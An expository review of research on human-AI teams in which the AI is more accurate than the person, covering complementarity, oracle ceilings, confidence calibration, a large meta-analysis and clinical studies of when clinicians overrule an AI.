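# Human-AI teams when the AI is more accurate than the human

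## What it means for a team to beat its better member

A human-AI team is a person and an AI system working on the same decision. For example, a radiologist and an image classifier may both look for a tear in a knee, or a fact-checker and a language model may both judge the same claim. People usually form such teams in the hope that each side will catch some of the other's mistakes. That hope is harder to justify when the AI alone is right more often than the person. The person may still correct some of the AI's mistakes, but may also introduce errors in cases the AI got right.

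### Three ways to share a decision

In most research, the AI offers an answer and the human makes the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments on human-AI teams, and more than 95% of the systems in them worked this way. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recent trial, in which 70 US physicians worked through diagnostic cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before answering and others wrote down their own answer first, but in both groups the physician submitted the final answer.

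Under deferral, a deferral rule decides in each case whether to use the AI's answer or the human's. The human doesn't need to see the AI's answer. The simplest rule hands a case to the human whenever the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested rules of this kind, which they called routing and hybridization.

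The remaining arrangement is to have both members answer independently and merge their answers by a formula. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) does this for a task in which people and language models pick the genuine one of two versions of a neuroscience abstract. Each member's choice enters a logistic regression as a number whose sign shows the option chosen and whose size shows the member's confidence. Fitting the regression determines how much weight each member gets. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring rule instead, because answers in medical diagnosis are open-ended. A diagnosis in place *r* on someone's list gets 1/*r* points, multiplied by a weight for the source. This rule can select an answer nobody put first.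 If every weight is 1, a diagnosis in second place on three lists scores 1.5 and beats three different first choices with one point each.

### Complementarity and augmentation

A team shows augmentation when it is more accurate than the human alone. It shows complementarity, sometimes called synergy, when it is more accurate than its better member. The better member is the human or the AI, whichever is more accurate alone on the task as a whole.

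When the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can achieve augmentation by copying the AI's answer every time, as Steyvers and Kumar (2023) observe in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. This raises the question of why the person is involved. Copying cannot achieve complementarity, because it only matches the AI's accuracy.

Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks that had the same experimental design and the same AI accuracy, 73%. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the team 69%, which was 14 points better than people alone but 4 points worse than the AI alone. On classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the team 90%, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

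A team that outperforms a person working alone is easy to mistake for a success, even when the AI alone would have done better. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) re-examined studies that credited AI explanations with improving team decisions. In one, people alone detected deceptive hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy, the team with 74.6% and the AI with 87.0%. In every study in the paper's table, the team did better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The average across the field looks similar. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), teams scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone but 0.35 below the better member.

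Augmentation is still the right test when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out using the AI on its own. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85%, and those who saw it afterward scored 82%. If a physician has to sign the diagnosis, that gain is the relevant result. The trial did not show complementarity, because the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's abstract), which was higher than either team's score, though not significantly.

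Complementarity has weaknesses as a measure too. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that two members who perform very poorly can achieve it by doing slightly better together than the better one does alone. A gain of a tenth of a point counts the same as a gain of ten points, however much time and effort it takes. Complementarity can also be established only afterwards, on cases whose true answers are available.

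Whether a team beats its better member also depends on which human serves as the baseline. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), the team's mean score across participants was 0.534, compared with 0.484 for the better of the human-only and AI-only benchmarks. This shows complementarity for the average participant, but some individuals' teams may have done worse than the AI would have done alone.

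### Opportunity, risk and the oracle ceiling

Whether a team can beat its better member depends on which cases each member gets wrong. There are four possibilities for each case: both the human and the AI are right, only the human is right, only the AI is right, or both are wrong. Shi and colleagues sorted 3,957 questions into these four groups. The questions were about overseeing AI systems, such as whether a model is lying or whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The "human" was a committee of three people who voted, and the AI was Anthropic's Sonnet.

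| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human right** | 49.8% (both right) | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| **Human wrong** | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% (both wrong) |

The opportunity is the share of cases where the human is right and the AI is wrong, so switching to the human's answer corrects an error. The risk is the share where the human is wrong and the AI is right, so switching introduces an error. The oracle ceiling, here 78.0%, is the accuracy of an ideal chooser that picks a right answer whenever either member has one, and so fails only where both are wrong.

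The most that any chooser can gain over the better member follows by subtraction:

- AI accuracy = both right + risk = 65.3%
- human accuracy = both right + opportunity = 62.5%
- oracle ceiling = both right + opportunity + risk = 78.0%

The ceiling is therefore the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, or equally the human's accuracy plus the risk. The AI is the better member when the risk is larger than the opportunity. A team can beat its better member by at most the smaller of the risk and the opportunity. When the AI is more accurate, that limit is the opportunity, which cannot exceed the AI's error rate.

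A real chooser gains less than a perfect one, because it follows the human in some risk cases (where only the AI is right) and misses some opportunity cases (where only the human is right). Its gain over the AI is the number of opportunity cases in which it follows the human, minus the number of risk cases in which it does. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a corresponding condition for yes-or-no decisions, assuming that the AI is more accurate than the human and that the team always keeps an answer on which both agree. The team then beats the AI exactly when the human is right in more than half of the cases where the team follows the human against the AI.

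Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and a human is right on 70 of the same cases. The human could be right on anywhere from none to all of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong.

| Cases in 100 | Human misses everything the AI misses | Errors independent | No case on which both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 63 | 60 |
| Opportunity | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Risk | 20 | 27 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 3 | 0 |
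| Oracle ceiling | 90 | 97 | 100 |

If the human fails wherever the AI fails, no chooser can improve on the AI. If the human happens to be right on all ten of the AI's errors, a perfect chooser never errs. If their errors are independent, the human is right on 70% of the AI's errors, or seven of the ten. So the average accuracies are not enough to determine whether the team can beat the AI, or whose answer a chooser should use. Campagner and colleagues build on a theorem by Peng and others that a uniform rule for combining answers cannot in general achieve complementarity if it uses only the two overall accuracies.

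Seven cases is probably too optimistic for most real pairs. In Shi and colleagues' data, the opportunity was 12.7%, but it would have been about 21.7% if the errors had been independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, where 0 means no association and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases. In the example, that correlation would cut the opportunity from seven cases to between one and two. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found positively correlated errors when they compared people's forecasts with those of language models. Telling a model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

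Still, people's errors tend to overlap less with a machine's than machines' errors do with one another. The two models that Shi and colleagues compared had an error correlation of 0.60. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) estimated that in image classification, the underlying confidence of humans and machines had a correlation of around 0.4, against roughly 0.7 between two humans or two machines. (The paper tested whether a mixed pair beats a pair of humans and a pair of machines, not whether it beats its own better member.) A weaker member can also remain useful. In the diagnostic data of Zöller and colleagues, four of the five language models outperformed the average physician. Yet when a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model.

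Steyvers and Kumar distinguish teams that had no opportunity to beat their better member from teams that had one but didn't use it. They suggest comparing the human's final decisions with a statistical combination of the two independent answers. The joint table provides another check. In one set of knee MRI readings that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, the radiologists were right 76% of the time and a simulated AI 80%. Their counts imply that only the radiologists were right in 14% of cases (the opportunity), only the AI was right in 18% (the risk), and at least one was right in 95% (the oracle ceiling). The radiologists made the final decisions and were right 77% of the time, which was below the AI's accuracy despite the large opportunity to exceed it.

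The ceiling applies only when the team must choose one of the two original answers. People who talk a case through with an AI may reach a third answer, as Ferrario and colleagues stress, and on a numerical estimate the two can settle on a value in between. Even on a yes-or-no question, a team can end up with an answer that neither member started with. In a study of spinal X-rays in the same collection by Campagner and colleagues, the final decision was right in 10 of the 14 readings where doctor and AI had both been wrong at first, but wrong in 16 readings where both had been right.

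### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

To find the opportunity cases without knowing the correct answers, a chooser needs some sign of who is likely to be right in each case. The usual sign is confidence, a number meant to give the probability that an answer is right. A language model's confidence can be a number it states, or the share of times it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. People typically rate their confidence on a short scale.

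Confidence can be good in two separate ways. It is calibrated if answers given with confidence *p* are right a fraction *p* of the time, so 80% of answers marked 0.8 are right. It discriminates well if right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

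The AI in the earlier example, which is right on 90 cases in 100, would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 0.9 confidence in every answer. But its AUROC would be 0.5, because right and wrong answers would get the same score. A deferral rule that sends 20 cases to the human could then only pick them at random. On average, the AI would have been right on 18 of those cases. A human who is 70% accurate on every kind of case would be right on 14, so the team would get 86 right instead of the AI's 90.

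Suppose instead that the same AI assigns a confidence of 1.0 to 80 answers, all of them right, and 0.5 to the other 20, of which 10 are right. The AI is still perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is now about 0.94. If the same human takes those 20 cases and gets 14 right, the team gets 94 of the 100 right, without either member having become more accurate.

Real scores fall between these extremes. For stated confidence, Shi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. For the human committees, they used agreement among members as the confidence score, which had an AUROC of 0.64.

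The literature does not consistently distinguish "calibration" from "discrimination". Yáñez and colleagues call confidence calibrated when accuracy rises with it, which is closer to discrimination. Psychologists use the term "metacognitive sensitivity" for how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones.

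## The meta-analysis: teams lose when the AI is the stronger member

Results vary across experiments on human-AI teams, as they did for the hotel reviews and the birds in the previous section. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did worse than their better member alone. The losses came mainly from experiments in which the AI was stronger, while teams in which the human was stronger tended to do better than either member alone.

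### Collecting and comparing the experiments

The meta-analysis drew on a search of three research databases for papers published between January 1, 2020 and June 30, 2023. The search returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Each had to report an original experiment and give the performance of the human, the AI and the team on some quantitative measure, along with the number of participants and the spread of their scores. The meta-analysis excluded simulations, such as studies that only calculate what a deferral rule would have achieved on old data. It also excluded tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone.

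The 74 papers contained 106 experiments. Many tested several versions of the AI or used several measures of performance, so the experiments supplied 370 comparisons, known as effect sizes.

Some experiments measured accuracy, others error or the quality of a piece of writing. Hedges' *g* puts such results on one scale:

*g* = *J* × (team's mean score − baseline's mean score) / standard deviation

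The standard deviation measures how much scores vary between participants. *J* corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate standardized differences. It is slightly below 1, for example 0.98 for two groups of about 25 people. The baseline is the human alone for augmentation, and whichever of the human and the AI does better alone for complementarity. A negative *g* means the team did worse than the baseline. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

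The change in accuracy that a given *g* represents depends on the standard deviation of participants' scores. A *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3 percentage points if the standard deviation is 10 points, but only about 0.9 points if it is 4.

The 370 effect sizes are not independent, because several often come from the same participants or share a control group. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a three-level model, which accounts for chance differences in who took part, differences between conditions in the same experiment, and differences between experiments. This keeps an experiment with ten conditions from counting as ten experiments.

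### What they found

The table gives the main estimates, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Comparisons | Number | Team against better member | Team against human alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 [−0.39, −0.07] | +0.64 [0.53, 0.74] |
| AI stronger | 249 | −0.54 [−0.71, −0.37] | +0.74 [0.63, 0.85] |
| Human stronger | 121 | +0.46 [0.28, 0.66] | +0.40 [0.25, 0.54] |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 [−0.44, −0.10] | +0.65 [0.54, 0.76] |
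| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 [−0.09, 0.48] | +0.52 [0.11, 0.93] |
| AI's explanation shown | 142 | −0.25 [−0.43, −0.06] | +0.62 [0.51, 0.73] |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 [−0.41, −0.01] | +0.65 [0.52, 0.78] |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 [−0.31, 0.07] | +0.59 [0.47, 0.71] |
| No confidence shown | 269 | −0.29 [−0.50, −0.08] | +0.66 [0.52, 0.81] |

The largest contrast is between the second and third rows. With a stronger AI, people gained a lot from its help, but the team still fell well short of what the AI achieved alone. With a stronger human, the team beat both members. (In that row the two columns describe the same comparison, because the human is the better member. The estimates differ only because they come from different regressions. When the authors analyzed those 121 comparisons on their own, both came out at +0.39.)

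The overall figure of −0.23 therefore depends on the mix of experiments. The AI was the better member in two thirds of the comparisons. If the human had been the better member more often, the overall result would have been a smaller loss, or even a gain.

Task type mattered too. Teams lost on decision tasks, in which participants choose among fixed options or give a number. They seemed to gain on creation tasks, in which participants produce something open-ended, such as text or code, but this gain could be chance because it is based on only 34 comparisons. The difference between the two task types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do.

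Creation tasks may also have done well partly because the AI systems of 2020 to 2023 were weak at them. On these tasks, teams outscored the AI alone by 1.07 and the human alone by 0.52, which suggests that the human was usually the stronger member. On decision tasks the order was reversed, with teams 0.22 ahead of the AI and 0.65 ahead of the human. The meta-analysis used a separate regression for each characteristic, so it cannot separate the effect of task type from the effect of which member was stronger. Results also varied among decision tasks. Teams lost heavily on yes-or-no questions (−0.53) and numerical estimates (−0.81), but not when choosing among several categories (+0.11, not significantly different from zero).

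Researchers have put much effort into having the AI explain its answers or show how confident it is, hoping that people will then know when to overrule it. Neither feature significantly changed how teams performed compared with their better member or with the human alone. Expertise did not help on average either, with an estimate of −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

### The hotel reviews and the birds

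Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative strength with the hotel-review and bird tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people were better than it only on birds.

The result for hotel reviews requires no skill at all in deciding when to trust the AI. Suppose people accept the AI's answer in a fraction *q* of cases, picked at random, and use their own answer in the rest. Since people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, the team's expected accuracy is then

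55 + *q* × (73 − 55)

This equals the team's actual 69% when *q* is 14/18, or about 78%. Participants may have behaved differently. They could have caught some of the AI's errors while wrongly overruling it even more often, and the averages would look the same. But they would still have scored higher by accepting every answer.

Choosing at random between the person's answer and the AI's cannot explain the bird result. People alone were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, so random choice would score somewhere between the two, but the team scored 90%. Of every 100 birds, people alone got 19 wrong. If each final answer came from either the person or the AI, the AI must have been right on at least 9 of those 19, and people must have recognized many of those cases. If the errors were independent, the AI would have been right on about 14 of the 19, and the team's net gain of 9 would be almost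 two thirds of what a perfect chooser could have gained.

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Malone says much the same in *When humans and AI work best together*, an MIT Sloan article for managers. The hypothesis is plausible for these two tasks. The AI got 27 of every 100 reviews wrong. On a yes-or-no question, coin flips would be right on 13.5 of those 27, and people with 55% accuracy would be right on about 15, assuming independent errors. In theory, the team could gain a lot from those 15 correct answers, but nearly all of them would be luck, and whoever chooses between the person's answer and the AI's can't tell in advance which guesses will be lucky.

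Some of the AI's mistakes with birds may have been obvious. Cabrera and colleagues told some participants about its weak spots, such as confusing red-headed with red-bellied woodpeckers 80% of the time. Someone who can tell the two apart can overrule the AI without knowing when it tends to fail. The hotel-review AI also had weak spots, and was only 20% accurate on a group of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. A participant who knew this could have reversed its answer on those reviews and been right 80% of the time, even without being good at spotting fakes. So what people know about the AI's errors can matter as much as how good they are at the task.

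The bird and hotel-review tasks illustrate the pattern well but are weak evidence for it, because each condition had between 22 and 25 participants and the tasks differ in many ways besides human accuracy. The evidence for the general pattern is the contrast across all 370 comparisons, which is also correlational because nobody randomly assigned tasks to have a stronger human or a stronger AI.

### Is the better member too hard a baseline?

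Every measured score includes some luck. Taking the higher of two scores tends to favor the luckier member, so the better member looks a little better than it is, and the team looks worse by comparison. This could produce a negative average even if teams were exactly as good as their better member.

To estimate the size of the bias, suppose the human and the AI are equally good, the AI's score is exact, and the human score is the average of 25 people. That average has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, so the higher of the two scores will, on average, overstate the true level by 0.2/√(2π), or about 0.08 on the scale of *g*. If the AI's score is just as noisy, the overstatement is about 0.11, which would be a substantial part of −0.23.

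That is the worst case, however, and the bias almost disappears once one member is clearly ahead, because luck then rarely changes which score is higher. With a true gap of 0.4 standard deviations, the bias falls from 0.08 to about 0.002. The gaps in these experiments were usually much larger. Where the AI was stronger, teams scored about 0.7 above the human and 0.5 below the AI, so the two were roughly 1.3 standard deviations apart. Noise in the baseline probably accounts for a little of the overall loss and very little of the −0.54.

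The referees did not raise this problem in their reports, which Nature Human Behaviour published with the authors' replies as *Peer Review Information*. The first version of the paper covered only 25 papers and measured synergy as a ratio of averages. One referee objected that people stay involved in bail decisions and radiology because of rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture. The referee also expected teams to rarely beat their better member as AI improved, partly because researchers tend to study tasks that AI does well. A referee of the revised version asked for separate results for cases where the human was stronger and cases where the AI was, and the authors added them to the supplement.

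The bias makes a result in the team's favor more convincing, because the team has beaten an inflated baseline. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* found that the average team beat its better member. It also repeatedly redrew the sample of participants to test whether the gain could be due to the particular people who took part, and got a *p*-value of 0.0001.

The baseline in each experiment is whichever member turned out to be better, which may not have been known in advance. Across all 370 comparisons, teams scored 0.64 higher on average than the human alone and 0.30 higher than the AI alone, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62 for the AI comparison. So neither always using the human nor always using the AI would have beaten the teams on average in these experiments. A hospital can fairly compare its team with the better member if it has tested both its radiologists and its software, but without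 those tests it doesn't know which is better.

### How far the finding reaches

The most important limit concerns who decides. Because people had the final say in nearly all of the systems, the results show that this arrangement usually wastes some of a stronger AI's accuracy. They say little about deferral. (A later section takes up why people with the final say overrule a stronger AI badly.)

Only three of the 106 experiments fixed in advance which part of the work each member would do. Together they supplied four effect sizes, averaging +0.22 against the better member, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. That is far too little data for a conclusion, but the individual results are worth a look:

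| Experiment | Division of labor | Human alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2021) | Physical therapists comment on features of a patient's case and the AI makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
| Hemmer and colleagues (2023) | The AI keeps the images on which it expects to be more reliable than a person and passes on the rest | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Lai and colleagues (2022) | The AI drafts a summary and a person edits it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 out of 7 | 5.5 out of 7 |

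In the first two experiments the AI was the better member, and the team beat it by 6 and 9 points. In the third the human was better, and the team did worse than the human alone. This reverses the overall pattern in the meta-analysis, though three experiments could easily produce this result by chance. Still, they show that complementarity is possible when the AI is stronger and not guaranteed when the human is. The image experiment used deferral, which worked with people who were 8 points less accurate than the AI.

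Effects also vary widely around the averages. About 98% of the variation in the comparisons with the better member reflects real differences between conditions and experiments, and the rest is sampling error. The standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.1, nearly five times the size of the average loss. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about 42% of them are above zero, as are about a third of those where the AI was stronger. These two estimates are rough, since a bell curve may fit poorly if a few extreme experiments account for much of the spread. But the raw counts are similar to the overall estimate: the team beat its better member in 140 of the 315 comparisons that measured accuracy on decision tasks. The average of −0.54 is therefore a reason for caution when planning a particular team, but not a reliable prediction of how that team will perform.

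The average is fairly solid. Leaving out any single effect size, experiment or paper gives an estimate between −0.28 and −0.19, and excluding 11 outliers gives −0.25. Standard tests showed no sign that journals had favored one kind of result on complementarity, but they did show signs of this for augmentation, so the +0.64 may be too high.

Finally, the experiments are old by the standards of AI. The search ended in June 2023, and many of the experiments used simple statistical models. Others were "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which the researchers control or fake the AI's output. Results had been improving, with the average difference between the team and its better member going from −0.56 for papers from 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, +0.01 for 2022 and +0.11 for the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues saw this as possible progress, perhaps because researchers had begun designing their studies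 to produce complementarity.

### Did people have a chance to learn?

To overrule an AI well, a person has to know where it goes wrong, and people usually learn this by seeing the correct answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answer during the main task. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice.

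The team's estimated performance relative to its better member was +0.12 when participants received feedback and −0.17 when they didn't. This difference is suggestive at best. The Bayes factor was 2.4, meaning the data are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't.

Splitting the studies by whether the AI explained its answers gave a clearer result. With explanations but no feedback, teams did clearly worse than their better member, at −0.31. With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was +0.30, although its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. The Bayes factor in favor of feedback making a difference was 21 in studies with explanations. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without them. This may be why explanations looked useless in the original analysis. People can check an explanation, but they can't learn which explanations to distrust unless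 they find out which answers were wrong.

The evidence for this is thin, since only 24 effect sizes combine explanations with feedback. No study in the collection varied feedback experimentally, so studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues reran the analysis with each of the original study characteristics added in turn, and the direction of the effects held in all 12 models, though adding characteristics one at a time cannot rule out that a combination of them explains the effects.

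What people learn also matters. In three datasets with case-by-case records, participants came to align with a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals. That kind of learning reduces the team's loss, but at its limit people are just copying the AI. For a team to outperform the AI alone, people have to learn which of its answers to reject. Most of the studies with feedback reported only averages over all cases, so we can't tell from them how well people learned to do this.

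### Newer evidence from language models

The improvement up to 2023 has not carried over to generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. *AutoAnalysis*, the later meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first. Its estimate for teams compared with their better member alone is −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. Removing 8 outliers from the 54 experiments changed the estimate to −0.20, which is still clearly negative.

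Those 54 experiments are a small part of the literature. Of the 1,955 effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show whether people perform better with AI, but not whether the team performs better than the AI alone.

The newer data partly repeat the earlier pattern. Teams outperformed people working alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, as they did in the 2024 results, but not when the human was stronger. Complementarity requires a team to outperform its better member, so the gain of 0.46 that strong humans got from weaker AI in the older studies may not hold for language models.

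Teams that divided the labor, for example by giving the two members different subtasks, did better relative to their better member (*p* = 0.031). *AutoAnalysis* tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and it treats this result as an idea for future experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the data. The authors checked 30 papers themselves at each stage. A second AI model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked.

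Medicine has fewer studies to pool. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In the two that reported combined scores for diagnosis and management, clinicians with a language model scored 4.9 percentage points higher than clinicians without one, but the predicted range for a new setting was from 32 points worse to 41 points better. In studies that also tested the model alone, the team did not always beat it. A broader meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues covered 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, it found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams beat both members less often than expected.

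One recent result suggests that the form of the interaction matters. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who worked with a language model improved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average. The paper calls this synergy, but it is augmentation in the sense used here, because the comparison is with the human alone. Unusually, people improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, and even with a weak model that scored below the typical person. In a second dataset, where the AI gave one-way advice, teams gained nothing on the cases the AI got wrong. Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis resemble that second dataset.

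## How a person with the final say can make a stronger AI less accurate

To find the point in a decision where a person with the final say loses some of a stronger AI's accuracy, researchers need three records for every case: the answer the person gave alone, the AI's answer, and the person's final answer. The averages in the previous section don't show where that loss occurs.

The person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight patterns. Campagner and colleagues counted how often each pattern occurred in seven clinical studies. In the knee MRI study described earlier, radiologists classified a lesion, saw a simulated AI's answer, and then kept or changed their answer. Their 1,548 readings divide as follows:

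| Radiologist's first answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Readings | Final answer compared with the AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | Same |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | Worse |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | Better |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | Same |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | Same |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | Worse |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | Better |
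| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | Same |

In the four patterns marked "same", the final answer is right exactly when the AI's is, so these readings can't make the team's accuracy differ from the AI's. In the other patterns, the radiologists corrected the AI 203 times (202 + 1) and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 249 times (238 + 11). They therefore got 46 fewer readings right than the AI did, for an accuracy of 77.3% against the AI's 80.2%.

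Nearly all of this comes from the 440 readings in which the radiologist kept a first answer that contradicted the AI's. The radiologist was right in 202 of them, or 46%. Accepting the AI's answer in all 440 would have given 238 right answers.

A team can be less accurate than its AI only if the human rejects some of the AI's right answers. Discussions of AI in medicine often warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong answer, but this can't put the team below the AI, because the AI is wrong in those cases too. In this study, radiologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one only 21 times, and each time the team missed a chance to beat the AI.

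### When overruling the AI pays off

The same arithmetic explains the condition from Campagner and colleagues given earlier: on yes-or-no questions, a team with a stronger AI beats it exactly when more than half of the overrules are right, provided that shared answers always stand. The proof is short:

1. Compare the final answer with the AI's, case by case. Cases in which both are right or both are wrong make no difference, which leaves the four patterns marked "better" or "worse".
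2. In two of those four, the person abandons an answer that the AI shared. That can't happen if shared answers always stand.
3. Only overrules remain. On a yes-or-no question, an overrule is right exactly when the AI is wrong. So the team's accuracy minus the AI's accuracy equals the share of cases with a right overrule minus the share with a wrong one.
4. This difference is positive if, and only if, more than half of the overrules are right.
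5. Because the AI is more accurate than the person, a team that beats the AI beats the person as well, and so achieves complementarity.

People sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI, as the radiologists did 12 times. Campagner and colleagues extend the condition to cover these cases. For the team to beat the AI, the number of right overrules minus wrong ones must be greater than the number of harmful departures from shared answers minus helpful ones.

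The idea goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared clinicians with statistical formulas. Meehl thought formulas were usually more accurate, except in uncommon "broken leg" cases where a person rightly sees that the formula is wrong. For example, if a formula predicts from someone's habits that they will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows they broke a leg this morning should ignore the prediction. The broken leg is side information, meaning something the human knows about a case that is not in the AI's input.

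Broken-leg cases give people a chance to improve on the AI, but the team gains from them only if people spot real exceptions more often than they imagine false ones.

Being right in more than half of overrules can be hard, because disagreement with a stronger AI is itself evidence that the person is wrong. In the earlier example, the AI is right on 90 cases in 100 and the human on 70, with independent errors. They disagree on 34 cases, of which the AI is right on 27 and the human on 7. A person who insisted on their own answer every time would therefore be right in 21% of overrules. To break even, they would have to insist 27/7, or about 3.9, times as often when they are right as when they are wrong. In general, to improve on the AI, the ratio of these two rates has to exceed the risk (cases only the AI gets right) divided by the opportunity (cases only the human gets right).

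The MRI radiologists needed a much lower ratio, because their accuracy was close to the AI's. Only the AI was right in 284 readings and only the radiologist in 223, so the radiologists had to be 1.27 times as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one. They kept 91% of their right answers and almost as large a share of their wrong ones (84%), a ratio of 1.08.

### Results from seven clinical studies

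In the other six studies, clinicians also answered alone before they saw the AI's answer. The percentages below come from the pattern counts in Campagner and colleagues.

| Study | Readings | Human alone | AI alone | Final answer | Overrules that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 1,548 | 76.3% | 80.2% | 77.3% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 840 | 59.3% | 70.0% | 66.4% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 5,149 | 73.0% | 83.5% | 77.9% | 39% |
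| Endoscopy, inflammation | 4,480 | 77.7% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 4,336 | 82.6% | 80.0% | 84.2% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 10,580 | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 288 | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 83% |

In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the human, and no team beat the AI. In the last three, where the human was more accurate, every team beat both of its members, although the human and the AI were only three readings apart on the spinal X-rays.

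The ECG readers were better than the MRI radiologists at choosing when to overrule the AI. They kept 86% of their right answers and 59% of their wrong ones, a ratio of 1.45. But they finished further below the AI, because its lead over them was larger and they needed a ratio of 2.1 to match it. So more discerning people can still lose more accuracy if the AI is further ahead of them.

In the four failures, clinicians stuck to their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements with the AI, and were wrong more than half the time when they did. In the three successes, they stuck to it in 47% to 73%. Campagner and colleagues describe the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest otherwise, because discouraged clinicians should have overruled the AI less in the failures than in the successes.

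The studies are weak evidence for a general law. All four stronger AIs were simulated, while two of the three weaker ones were real systems. The effect of an AI's strength therefore can't be separated from the effect of simulating it, and a simulated AI's mistakes may be harder or easier to spot than a real one's. Some samples were also small. The MRI study had 12 radiologists, and the spinal X-ray study had seven orthopedists looking at 12 X-rays. The totals don't always match the descriptions either. For example, 12 radiologists and 120 scans should give 1,440 readings, not 1,548.

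If every reading is treated as independent, the loss in accuracy is less than one standard error in the inflammation study and slightly more than two in the MRI and ECG studies. This assumption overstates the precision because the same readers and images recur. Only the bleeding study shows a loss far too large to be due to chance.

### Physicians working with language models

Newer studies that use a language model instead of a simulated AI have found similar results. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, physicians with the final say scored higher than physicians without AI but no higher than the AI alone. Two studies from 2026 give more detail about what happens between the AI's answer and the person's final decision.

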